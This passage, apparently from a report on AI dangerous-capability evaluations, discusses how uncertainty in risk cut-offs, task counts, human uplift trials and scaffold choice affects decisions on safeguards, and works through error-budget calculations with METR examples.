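Adding more tasks cannot reduce the combined uncertainty below the 5 points that come from the cut-off. Halving the uncertainty in the cut-off to 2.5 points would reduce the combined uncertainty to 4.3 points with the original 200 tasks. Anthropic had partly this problem with its biology thresholds. Its models already passed most of the quick tests, and more questions of the same sort would not have shown how much danger those passes implied.

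This calculation assumes that better evidence could reveal the right cut-off. By contrast, someone with the authority to decide can end a disagreement about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to do so.

A fixed cut-off is also useful before anyone knows exactly where it should be. Doctors diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5%, even though the risk of complications rises gradually, so that similar patients get the same diagnosis. With a published AI cut-off, similar models would likewise get the same safeguards, provided that developers used the same test. Precise scores would then be useful even if the cut-off was slightly wrong. But the error would affect every model, so evaluators would still need to revise the cut-off as evidence accumulated.

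### A target that moves

When European guidelines lowered the treatment goals for LDL cholesterol, error limits designed for higher levels became outdated, although the instruments were as good as before. AI changes much faster. Hong and colleagues started their trial on 26 June 2025, added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as these became available, and published their paper almost eight months after the trial began. If scores on a relevant test rose by a hypothetical one point a month, the newest models would by then have been about 8 points ahead of those available at the start, more than twice the standard error of the 200-task evaluation.

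Preparation takes even longer. METR reports that a team of four worked on the trial for over a year, while companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing training and a planned release. METR therefore wants regular trials to run alongside quick benchmarks, instead of a new trial for every model. Safeguards can then become stricter if a trial finds more danger than expected. This plan works only if a developer can reverse a release, which is not possible once anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies.

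Faster studies might help too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant received either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing a new model with an old one does not require a group without AI, so evaluators could repeat such a study with each new generation of models.

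But errors accumulate over a chain of comparisons. If each comparison had an independent error of 15%, the estimated change across four generations would have an error of roughly 30%, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. An occasional comparison with people working without AI would limit this accumulation. The pilot measured research speed on only one task, so evaluators would still have to show that the design works for other dangers.

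### Where to spend effort

A developer should reduce the largest uncertainty first and stop adding tasks once other uncertainties dominate. For n independent tasks and a true score of p, the combined uncertainty is

total = √( p(1 − p)/n + B² )

where B stands for everything that more tasks leave unchanged, such as uncertainty about the cut-off. With 200 tasks and a B of 5 points, the total is 6.1. Reducing B by one point would lower it to 5.3, while reducing the standard error by one point would lower it only to 5.6.

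Incomplete elicitation may bias the score, so it belongs in the error budget but outside the square root. It is worth checking first when it could shift the score by as much as 12 points and a check costs only $2,000.

After that, the choice between improving the cut-off and adding tasks depends on cost. METR estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which would buy 475 more tasks at the hypothetical price of $4,000 each. Those tasks would reduce the total uncertainty from 6.1 points to about 5.3. A trial at the same price would do equally well if it reduced the uncertainty in the cut-off from 5 points to about 4.1. It is a matter of judgement whether a trial would achieve that, but several developers could use its results.

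Adding tasks may do little to make an evaluation more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents and estimated how reliably each ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because each benchmark covered only a few scaffolds, even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. The choice of scaffold probably affects decisions about safeguards even more than it affects rankings, because a scaffold that adds 5 points to every model's score can move a model over a threshold without changing the ranking.

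The developer can set a definite stopping point by borrowing the laboratory rule that imprecision should be at most half the within-person variation. If the standard error is half of B, random error makes the total only about 12% larger than B. The factor of a half is arbitrary here, as it is in the laboratory.

Suppose the developer believes that models with the same true score can differ in how dangerous they are by the equivalent of 6 points. Combining this with the 5 points for the cut-off gives a B of √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points. The standard error falls to half of B at about 160 tasks, fewer than the 203 in the original specification, and the developer would do better to spend the rest of the money on human trials. If a law instead set the cut-off at exactly 60% on this test, and the score had stopped rising with larger budgets, the developer would need all 203 tasks to show which side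 of the cut-off the model was on.
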